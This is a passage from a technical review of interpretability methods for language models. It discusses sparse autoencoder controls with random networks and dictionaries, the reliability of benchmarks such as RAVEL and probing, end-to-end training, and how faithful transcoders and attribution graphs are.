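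To score each latent, a language model described what activates it, then used the description to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a passage. In Pythia-6.9B, scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained network, while scores for noise inputs were near chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and random networks. In the smallest models, descriptions were less accurate for random networks than for trained ones, but this gap narrowed as the models grew. Loss recovered can't be compared this way because a random network predicts text very poorly with or without an SAE.

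One measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated it most and calculated the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token i. A latent that responds only to the word "file" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of ln 8, about 2.1. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random networks it was usually lower and did not rise in this way, so their latents mostly detected one token or a few. We might expect this, because the residual stream still contains the token's original vector at every depth.

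Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why SAEs find describable latents in random networks. The first is that text already has sparse structure and random layers preserve it, as in Heimersheim's example of a random matrix applied to sparse inputs.

The other explanation is that random layers make activations sparser than their inputs were. Heap and colleagues tested this by passing artificial sparse data and Gaussian noise through an untrained two-layer MLP. SAEs could describe the sparse inputs much more sparsely than the noise at the same explained variance. The difference was small for the MLP's outputs, which suggests that a random MLP can produce sparse-looking outputs from almost any input. They leave open which explanation matters more in transformers.

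#### How researchers responded

Several researchers blamed the scoring method. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to describe, and that all three examples from random networks in the paper's appendix were single-token latents. The commenter contrasted them with a latent from a trained network that tracks position in the text. Another commenter said they would bet strongly that latents from random networks are much worse than those from real language models.

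In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a version of their one-layer model with random weights. They found many latents that each responded to a single token, and could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

These replies are compatible with what Heap and colleagues now claim. An early version of their paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but in the revised version they explicitly do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained networks. They also note that a random network still performs simple computations, such as preserving the sparse structure of its input, and that an SAE might describe these faithfully. For example, a latent for "file" could correctly identify something that a random network carries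 from layer to layer. The experiment therefore shows that accurate descriptions don't require learned computation, but it doesn't show that SAEs are unfaithful, even to random networks.

Random networks can be a more revealing control when the input doesn't already contain the concepts of interest. Heap and colleagues cite Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), whose SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that rare words in a text already carry meaning, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare.

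### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues, whose experiments with artificial data appeared earlier, also tested SAEs on real language models. They kept the language model as it was and restricted what the SAE could learn, using three controls:

- With a frozen decoder, every decoder direction stays at its random starting value, but the encoder still learns.
- With a frozen encoder, every encoder direction stays at its random starting value. The SAE learns its activation thresholds and its decoder.
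- With a soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.

Each control was trained on 500 million tokens, with the same data and settings as the ordinary SAEs. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B and 131,072 for Llama 3 8B. The table shows averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160. Probing accuracy measures how well a simple classifier detects a labelled concept, such as a person's profession, from the one or five latents that best distinguish it. RAVEL is the city-editing test from the section on swapping latents.

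| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In single runs with an L0 of 160 or more, RAVEL scores were 0.72–0.74 for fully trained SAEs, 0.57–0.62 for SAEs with a frozen decoder, and reached 0.78 with a soft-frozen decoder. Descriptions of latents were nearly as accurate for the soft-frozen SAE as for the trained one (0.88 vs. 0.90). Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents had descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7 (guessing gives 0.5). One latent in the controls responded to words expressing kindness, and another to the names of sports teams.

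In the first version of the paper, Korznikov and colleagues wrote that these results, together with those on artificial data, suggest that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the current version, they conclude that standard tests are not enough to establish that a decomposition is meaningful. They say they want to improve evaluation standards, not to judge SAEs as a paradigm.

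The narrower conclusion is better supported, partly because no single control matched the trained SAE on every test. The paper's headline comparison uses the best control for each test, which was the soft-frozen SAE for reconstruction, descriptions and RAVEL, and the frozen-decoder SAE for probing.

Across all models and layers, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the controls in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Each SAE had only three runs, so failing to find a significant difference in the other comparisons is weak evidence that the trained SAEs and the controls were equally good.

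### How much a soft-frozen dictionary can learn

The control that comes closest to the trained SAE is also the least random. Let r be a decoder direction's starting value and u any direction perpendicular to it, both of length one. The soft-frozen decoder allows the direction to become

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

which has length one, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The SAE can choose u freely, so it can give every latent a substantial learned component.

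A component of 0.6 is large in Gemma's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions. Two random directions there typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, and the best match for a given direction among 73,728 random ones would have a similarity of only about 0.09. A soft-frozen latent can reach a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting value.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given model direction lying within the allowed range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They infer that the soft-frozen SAE must succeed by efficiently combining nearly random directions. The calculation rules out a close match, but a partial match can be enough for an edit. Suppose a latent's direction has a component of 0.6 along a model direction u, and the rest is random. If a later layer depends on the component along u, adding the latent's direction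 changes that component 60% as much as adding u would. The random part will usually have little effect on any particular quantity that later layers use.

This shows only what the soft-frozen SAE could learn, but a further experiment gives some evidence about what it did learn. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the largest possible learned component fell from 0.6 to 0.44 and then 0.31. The RAVEL score fell from 0.728 to 0.712 and then 0.681. When the directions were fixed at the same kind of random starting values, the score was 0.562. Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little the score fell while the directions could still move. But the larger drop when they could not move suggests that small learned components accounted for much of the soft-frozen SAE's advantage over the fully frozen one.

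Korznikov and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.8 after watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of training, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, yet most of its decoder directions had changed little. They suspect that SAEs get most of their performance from small adjustments to random directions.

However, the directions can keep improving after early progress on reconstruction, as the earlier experiments on modular arithmetic showed. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* also reports that, with enough training, separate SAEs for a layer of Pythia-410M reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the similarity expected of random dictionaries. Trained dictionaries therefore come to share directions that random ones lack, although these shared directions could still reflect the text more than the model's computation.

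### Which part of the SAE each test measures

A frozen decoder is a poor control for probing and description accuracy, because both depend only on when latents are active. The encoder determines this, and it is still trained when the decoder is frozen.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) demonstrated the problem using a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and two controls. One control kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder directions, so that each latent added another latent's direction. The other had a random encoder and decoder, with a threshold set to match the original SAE's L0.

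| SAE | Probing, five latents | Description accuracy | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Fully random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

The fully random SAE did clearly worse than the trained one on all three tests. But the shuffled SAE shows that description accuracy and probing are weak evidence of faithfulness, because almost every latent adds the wrong direction to the reconstruction and neither score changes beyond its usual noise. A researcher who steered with a well-described latent from this SAE would almost always be adding another latent's direction.

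The frozen encoder is the more relevant of Korznikov and colleagues' controls for both tests. It scored 0.64 on probing with one latent, well below the trained SAE's 0.72. In *SAEBench*, a probe on individual coordinates of the residual stream, with no SAE, scored 0.65 at the same layer. Training the encoder therefore improves the score, but much of the trained SAE's score can be reached without it.

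Probing scores start high partly because researchers use labels to pick the best latents from tens of thousands. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that some latents in a dictionary this large will match a concept by chance. Small differences between scores are also hard to interpret. For one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin estimates that scores from two single runs of a one-latent probe must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable.

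Probing is also a poor way to compare the quality of trained dictionaries. On artificial data with known directions, Chanin found that probes using 16 latents scored above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, even though the average cosine similarity between the learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

#### Why RAVEL scores need care

RAVEL is a better test in one respect, because it depends on the decoder as well as the encoder. But it inserts an edited reconstruction, so a dictionary can score lower because it reconstructs poorly, even if its variables are no worse. Poor reconstruction probably explains some of the low scores for the shuffled and fully random SAEs, and it may also have lowered the score for the frozen decoder, which explained only 57% of the variance.

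Two dictionaries with similar scores aren't necessarily equally good. RAVEL averages the cause and isolation scores, so an edit that does nothing gets 0 for cause, 1 for isolation and 0.5 overall.

At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, trained SAEs scored 0.51–0.53 on RAVEL and the controls scored 0.48–0.52. In one configuration, the frozen-decoder SAEs for Llama explained none of the variance and had chance-level probing accuracy, yet still scored 0.485. The edits seem to have had little effect at these layers regardless of the dictionary, perhaps because the model had already copied the relevant facts to other token positions. The near-ties are therefore very weak evidence about whether random dictionaries can separate a city's attributes.

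RAVEL also gives a dictionary a lot of help, because *SAEBench* trains a mask to choose which latents to swap, and the mask can select thousands of them. Any 2,304 random directions almost certainly span Gemma's whole activation space, so a large enough group could produce a useful edit even if none of its members represents the attribute. The mask can't choose how much each latent changes, because the new values come from the other city, and this limit may partly explain why fully frozen decoders do worse. Still, a good score is evidence about the selected group, not about each latent in it.

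### What a discriminating test would need

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three controls on the same data as any new SAE, running several seeds where possible, and reporting the gap on each test separately. The results above also suggest choosing the control to suit the test, with a random encoder for probing and descriptions and a random decoder for steering or ablation.

For an editing test, researchers should also compare dictionaries with similar L0 and reconstruction error, or add the error back after each edit. Otherwise, a difference in scores might reflect reconstruction quality. They could also limit every dictionary to the same small number of latents, choose those latents on some cities and score the edits on others. Without these limits, dictionaries might tie because the search for latents is powerful enough to find good edits in any of them.

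Comparisons with random networks need examples in which the current token alone doesn't determine whether a latent should activate. For instance, a latent for the financial meaning of "bank" should respond to the word in a passage about loans but not in one about rivers. A latent that only detects the token would fail this test. Passing wouldn't show that the network uses the distinction, but the test would stop single-token latents from inflating the score.

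A test must also give good dictionaries high scores, and some tests that give random dictionaries low scores fail to do this. *SAEBench* includes a test based on SHIFT, the method that Marks and colleagues used to remove gender from a profession classifier. The SAE in Chanin's experiment scored 0.208 on it, and both random controls scored about zero. But on artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When the test removed 500 latents, scores also fell as SAEs trained for longer.

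Even a test that passed all these checks would show only that a dictionary is better than chance. In the earlier example with directions p and c, dictionary B would beat any random control, even though its first latent is zero on an input where the next layer uses p. To rule out such a dictionary, either the test or the training target must depend on what the later layers compute.

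## Dictionaries trained on what the model does

Suppose again that a model's only activations are p and p + c, and that the next layer uses only p. An ordinary SAE also has to reconstruct c, and the sparsest way to do that is dictionary B, which absorbs p into its second latent. An SAE that only had to preserve the next layer's result could ignore c. It would need just one latent, with direction p and a value of 1 on both activations. This solution would have a lower L1 penalty than B, and its latent would match the variable that the model uses.

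This works only because no later layer uses c. If later layers used both p and c, dictionaries A and B would both preserve the output exactly, and the sparsity penalty would still favour B. Training on the model's behaviour can stop a dictionary from describing things the model doesn't use, but the sparsity penalty still rewards merging variables that occur together.

Researchers have tried two targets of this kind: the model's final predictions and the output of a single layer.

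### Training on predictions

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, spliced an SAE into GPT-2 Small during training. They kept the language model's weights fixed and adjusted the SAE to lower

loss = KL + λ‖z‖₁

The KL divergence that other researchers use to score a finished splice takes the place of the squared error here. A variant adds a third term, the average over all later layers k of

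‖âₖ − aₖ‖²

multiplied by a constant. Here aₖ is the original activation at layer k, and âₖ is the activation there when the SAE is spliced in earlier. The table compares three SAEs at layer 6 that do similar damage to the model's predictions.

| Training target | L0 | Latents in use | Added cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations (ordinary SAE) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
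| Predictions and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

For the same increase in cross-entropy, the end-to-end SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs, or fewer. With the same number of active latents, both kinds of end-to-end SAE added less than 45% as much cross-entropy as ordinary ones. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the ordinary SAEs more text or a larger dictionary did not noticeably close the gap. The latents of the variant that matches later layers were at least as easy to describe as those of ordinary SAEs. Many of an ordinary SAE's latents therefore seem to represent parts of the activation that hardly affect the model's next-token prediction.

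The risk is that the spliced model computes the right output differently from the original model. Suppose the activation is (3, 0), the second coordinate is zero on all real text, and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. An SAE that returns (0, 3) gives the same output, so its KL divergence is zero, but its latent writes to a coordinate that the model never uses. The squared error, which an ordinary SAE is trained to minimize, would be 18.

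Braun and colleagues found that inserting the purely prediction-trained SAE into GPT-2 moved activations at every later layer much further from the originals than inserting the ordinary SAE did. Two prediction-trained SAEs with different random seeds also learned quite different directions, which suggests that many sets of latents can produce the same predictions.

Matching later layers largely fixed both problems. Late-layer errors fell to about the same level as with the ordinary SAE, and separate training runs learned similar directions. But the extra term can only detect a different route if it changes later activations. In the example, the loss penalises swapping (3, 0) for (0, 3) if the next layer passes both coordinates along unchanged, but the penalty is zero if that layer adds them immediately, because the activations are identical from then on.

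#### How much of the gain comes from better latents

Karvonen's short extra training suggests that part of the improvement has little to do with which latents an SAE learns. The procedure trains on squared error as usual, then switches for the last 25 million tokens to

loss = ½(‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL)

and resets α for every batch so that the two terms have the same size. On Gemma 2 2B, this matched or beat training on both terms from the start at three of four sparsity levels. An update to the SAE's weight matrices that acts along only two directions gave more than half of the benefit. Other small corrections gave similar benefits, and combining them added little. Much of the damage that ordinary SAEs do thus appears to have one simple cause, and correcting it doesn't require a new dictionary. A lower KL divergence is therefore weak evidence that the individual latents are closer to the model's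 variables.

SAEs that Karvonen trained on both terms from the start also scored notably lower than the others on several SAEBench tests, including those for absorption and for editing a city's attributes, although their cross-entropy was similar. We would expect the absorption result if an output target leaves the incentive to merge variables in place. Karvonen suggests that these SAEs may instead be more faithful but score badly because the benchmark gives higher scores to neatly separated concepts, while the model's own representations may be more entangled. Training on predictions also prevents shuffling the activations, and the lack of shuffling may have hurt the SAEs regardless of the target.

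*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reverses the procedure by keeping the SAE fixed and fine-tuning the language model to work with its reconstructions. According to Karvonen, this achieves similar gains to end-to-end training with much less compute. However, fine-tuning changes the model, so an auditor would be explaining a slightly different model from the one they set out to explain.

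In *ScopeSAE* (2026), Zeng, Fu and colleagues use the model's behaviour to choose which activations the SAE reconstructs. They score each layer for every token by multiplying the layer's activation by the gradient of the next token's log-probability, then train one SAE on the highest-scoring activations. With 64 active latents per token, splicing its reconstructions into Llama 3.2 1B lowered the cross-entropy by 0.20, while an ordinary TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. They attribute the decrease to the SAE removing parts of the activation that don't help the prediction.

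A spliced model that predicts better than the original still behaves differently from it, so this result is not a sign of faithfulness. The true next token also determines the layer where the reconstruction is inserted, which could lower the loss even though, as Zeng and colleagues note, the activation itself comes from an ordinary run of the model.

### Transcoders and replacement models

A transcoder has the same equations as an SAE, but it takes an MLP layer's input x and predicts the layer's output. Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity penalty, where ŷ is the prediction. The latents therefore have to be useful for computing the output from the input, whereas an SAE's latents only have to reconstruct the output.

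Transcoders make it much easier to trace how latents affect each other. An SAE latent usually affects many neurons in the next MLP, and each neuron's response depends on what else is active. A transcoder replaces those neurons with latents whose inputs add up. Suppose one latent adds 2 units of a direction d to the residual stream, and a later latent's encoder row has a dot product of 0.5 with d. Leaving aside LayerNorm, the first latent contributes 1.0 to the later one's input regardless of what else is active.

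Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to cross-layer transcoders. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) z_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ

where z_k holds the latents that read layer k, and W_dec(k→ℓ) holds the directions they write to layer ℓ. Language models often repeat similar latents in successive layers to keep a signal strong, and a cross-layer transcoder can represent the whole chain with one latent. For one prompt about capital cities, this shortened the average path from the prompt to the answer from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

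Replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's predictions gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model at Anthropic, the largest cross-layer transcoder had 10 million latents. The resulting replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Separate transcoders for each layer did worse. The prompts were fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

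How closely a replacement matches the original model depends heavily on the prompts and on how much of the model researchers replace. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens, but only on prompts for a narrow set of tasks. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that replacing late layers of a vision model kept performance close to the original's, while replacing every layer made it clearly worse. Each replaced layer receives the imperfect output of earlier ones, so errors can build up.

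#### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model to study a single prompt. They fix the attention patterns (how much each token position draws on the others) and LayerNorm's scaling factors at their values from the original run. They also add each layer's transcoder error back as a constant. The resulting model reproduces every activation and output on that prompt. It would do so even with a badly trained transcoder, because the error terms correct whatever the transcoder gets wrong.

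With these parts fixed, every latent's input is an exact sum of contributions from earlier latents, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. An attribution graph shows the contributions as arrows. The strength of an arrow from latent s to latent t is

A = z_s · w(s→t)

where z_s is the value of s and w(s→t) is how much each unit of s adds to the input of t, summed over all the paths between them. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar latents by hand.

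The graph describes the local replacement model exactly, but the original model may work differently. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that researchers can't tell two mechanisms apart by their outputs if both behave the same on every test, so they also need to intervene on the original model.

### Checking the graphs against the original model

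Šekrst and Geld describe a well-known check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. The prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph shows latents for Texas becoming active before the answer "Austin". When researchers replaced these latents with ones for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". If the graph had been badly wrong, the predicted effects would probably not have appeared. Šekrst and Geld add that the check is only partly independent, because the directions the researchers changed came from the transcoder.

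Ameisen and colleagues ran a more detailed test on the sum 36 + 59. The graph for Haiku has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the answer. When the researchers reversed the sign of the latents for "ends in 6", the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the latents for "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. These results support the separation between last digit and size better than the exact account of the last digit.

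In a broader comparison using the 18-layer model, they ablated every latent in the graph on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later latents. The influence shown by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the size of the actual effect. This supports using the graphs to judge which latents affect which others, but the comparison ignored whether an effect was positive or negative.

In the other comparison, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original model and the local replacement model and compared how the activations responded. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. They diverged quickly over further layers, especially in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed LayerNorm factors cause most of the errors in size.

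Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better and matched the original's outputs more often, but they showed signs of slightly worse agreement in this test. Someone who chose between dictionaries by reconstruction alone could therefore pick the less faithful one.

Ameisen and colleagues explain why the checks on individual graphs are weaker than they look. A direct arrow between two latents is almost certain to pass because, with attention fixed, its strength comes from the same decoder and encoder directions that the experiment uses. Therefore, only the indirect effects test the graph. The researchers usually changed whole groups of latents, often to negative values, and reported the layer at which the change had the greatest effect.

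In some cases the graphs explain very little:

- After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It can't show why the model looked there, because it takes the attention patterns as given. The same problem hides how the model picks the right option in a multiple-choice question.
- For a request to write malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms. Nobody could trace where the model's refusal came from.
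- Graphs normally show only active latents. Haiku has latents for declining to answer, which familiar names switch off, and a graph leaves out latents that are off.

### A memorising latent that the layer lacks

A transcoder can fail even when it predicts a layer's output accurately. In August 2025, Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gave a simple example in an informal note that asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence. The layer computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, using two neurons per coordinate:

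|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

The two neurons give 0.4 and 0 when xᵢ is 0.4, and 0 and 0.4 when xᵢ is −0.4. Most coordinates of each input are zero, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this layer learns almost exactly the layer's own neurons.

Olah then made one input much more common than the others. It is p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...), with ones in the first three coordinates. When p made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder added a latent that recognises p and writes it out:

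y = p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

For instance, with λ = 1 and b = 2, this latent is 3 − 2 = 1 on p, which gives the correct output. It is zero on an input with a single 1. The layer processes p like any other input, so it has no equivalent of this latent. The latents for the first three coordinates also shifted so that they were no longer active on p.

The sparsity penalty favours memorising p. The layer's own method uses three active latents to handle p, one for each nonzero coordinate, while memorising uses one. Olah's penalty approximates the number of active latents, so memorising p reduces the penalty by nearly two thirds whenever p appears. The total reduction depends on how often p appears and how heavily training penalises active latents. In Olah's experiments, the product of these two factors determined whether a memorising latent formed.

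The transcoder's output is correct on p, so training on more copies of p would not reveal the problem, but a nearby input does. Suppose only the memorising latent from the example is active around p, and the input changes to (0.9, 1, 1, 0, ...). The latent falls to 0.9 and the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, ...), although the layer still returns 1 for the second and third coordinates.

#### Matching the layer's derivatives

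The difference shows up in the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. For the first three coordinates near p, the layer and the memorising latent have

J_layer = [1 0 0; 0 1 0; 0 0 1]

J_transcoder = [1 1 1; 1 1 1; 1 1 1]

with semicolons separating the rows. In the layer, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, each depends on all three. Olah proposes adding the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss:

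‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Calculating the full tables for a large layer would take a lot of computation, but multiplying both by a random vector v and comparing the results gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant.

In the toy problem, this removed the memorising latent, although the latents for the first three coordinates remained slightly off. A transcoder can still lower its training loss without being faithful by adding latents with large weights and very negative biases. These latents are barely active, so they add little to the sparsity penalty, but they change the derivatives a lot.

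Matching the layer's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable if the layer uses superposition. Suppose the layer spreads one feature across ten neurons that also help represent other features. When the feature is active, all ten neurons respond to small changes in the input. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong response for the feature itself and nine weak ones for the other things those neurons help represent, as a side effect of sharing neurons. A transcoder that matched the weak responses exactly would need latents for the interference between features that researchers hoped to remove.

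Olah did not test the method on a language model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of Gemma 3 layers and those of transcoders trained on them in the usual way. In late layers, the similarity was 0.1–0.2 lower for the transcoders than for a sparse selection of the layer's neurons.

### Steps that cross-layer transcoders skip

Olah argues that training a transcoder to imitate a model one layer at a time limits how much its computation can differ from the model's. Two sorting algorithms can produce the same final list, but if their memory contents must also match after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. This constraint is weaker for cross-layer transcoders. They also have to predict every layer's output, but a latent that reads an early layer can supply the outputs of later layers directly.

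Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network by hand to see whether this happens. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

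The second layer has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). If a = c = 1 and b = d = −1, then e = g = 1, f = h = 0, and i = 1.

With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Four of its first-layer latents each detected one of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and wrote the final answer directly. In this transcoder, i depends on the inputs but not on e or g, whereas in the real network, setting e to zero in the example changes i from 1 to 0. Separate transcoders for each layer did find the intermediate step.

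The penalty encourages such shortcuts because it is smaller for one latent that writes to several layers than for separate latents that each write to one. For each latent, the penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all its decoder directions. If a latent with a value of 1 writes a direction of length 1 to each of two layers, the joined vector has length √2, or about 1.41. Two separate latents, one for each layer, would have a total length of 2. Anthropic's version also passes each length through a function that levels off, which further lowers the relative penalty for sharing a latent across layers.

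Some evidence suggests the same effect occurs in language models. In GPT-2 Small, Lange and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer graphs traced nearly all of the answer to the first two layers.

The two methods also produced different explanations of how Gemma completes a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". Separate transcoders showed latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents were also active on other text, and steering them could change the verb's form. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to them and made the completion look like simple memorisation of the licence.

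Nobody knows which account is right, since the separate transcoders could have invented an intermediate step. The two Gemma dictionaries also came from different teams, so the cross-layer design may not be the only reason they differ. But Ameisen and colleagues had already seen something similar in their own graphs. With separate transcoders, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph showed none of this. They note that if this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the cross-layer version is unfaithful. A latent that merges repeated copies of a signal makes a graph easier to read, but researchers can't tell from the graph alone whether it has also skipped a real step.

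### A language model with known directions

Comparisons of transcoders with SAEs on real models have given mixed results. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and reported that they did at least as well as SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and ease of interpretation. But according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, transcoders in the Gemma Scope release did worse than SAEs trained on MLP outputs at all six layers tested. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) compared transcoders and SAEs with identical architectures in an image-generating model and found transcoders equal or slightly better.

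These comparisons mostly measure how well a dictionary reproduces activations or outputs for a given number of active latents. They can't show which method finds the units the model uses in its computation.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, October 2026) gets around this with a language model whose units are known. The model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active for each token, so its output is exactly a sum of eight known directions, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. The neurons are also easy to describe. Descriptions of them had an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 0.5 for guessing.

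They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, giving each the correct 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. The SAE reconstructed the MLP's output, and the transcoder predicted that output from the MLP's input. They then matched each neuron's true output direction to the most similar decoder direction in each dictionary and averaged the cosine similarities.

| Version | SAE | Transcoder |
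|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.465 | 0.709 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| BatchTopK | 0.411 | 0.701 |

The transcoder also had a lower error than the SAE, 1% compared with 3.8%. It did better on every measure in every version tested, including one with 16 active latents and a Matryoshka version. Across these versions, the SAE's similarity to the true directions stayed between 0.365 and 0.469. By comparison, 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would score about 0.24.

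The SAE did poorly even though the data fit its assumptions exactly. Every activation was a sparse sum of directions from a fixed dictionary, and the SAE had the right number of latents. The transcoder's task looks harder, since it must produce the output from the input alone. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the transcoder's success to its training target, because a latent that is convenient for describing outputs may not help compute them from inputs. For example, two neurons that often fire together are hard to separate using only the sum of their outputs, but easier to separate using the inputs if different input patterns activate them.

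The testbed probably favours transcoders because its layer, like a transcoder, is a wide set of sparse ReLU units. The advantage remained when the transcoder selected its active latents differently from the layer, but both always had the same kind of units. An ordinary MLP has many neurons active at once and may have no equivalent list of correct directions. The average also counts rarely active neurons as much as common ones, so a dictionary could recover the neurons that contribute most to the layer's output and still score poorly.

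Even the transcoder's directions were often far from the true ones. The cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, even though the dictionary was the right size and predicted the layer's output with an error of only 1%. The true directions in this test were the model's own neurons. Researchers usually reject neurons as units of analysis in ordinary models, although *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that many transcoder latents in those models are effectively single neurons.

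## Whether the model's own neurons explain it better

In an ordinary language model, nobody has a list of the correct directions, but anyone with the weights has a list of neurons. They are a demanding comparison for any dictionary because they are part of the computation by construction. An MLP's output is

MLP(x) = Σ aᵢwᵢ

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is the fixed vector that this neuron writes to the residual stream. The sum has the same form as a transcoder's prediction, but it has no error, and the model really does calculate every aᵢ. A latent can be easy to describe and absent from the model. A neuron is certainly present, and the doubt is whether people can understand it.

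Even so, a neuron isn't automatically a model variable. If two neurons each write part of a quantity and later layers use only the total, the variable is the total. Neurons also exist only inside MLPs, so an explanation in terms of neurons leaves out attention.

In most recent models, a neuron multiplies two numbers:

a = SiLU(g) · u

Here g and u are dot products of the input with two weight vectors. SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. If g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is about 5.7. If u is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its vector from the residual stream. Positive and negative activations can occur on quite different text, so many researchers count each neuron as two units, called poles.

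### Circuits made of neurons

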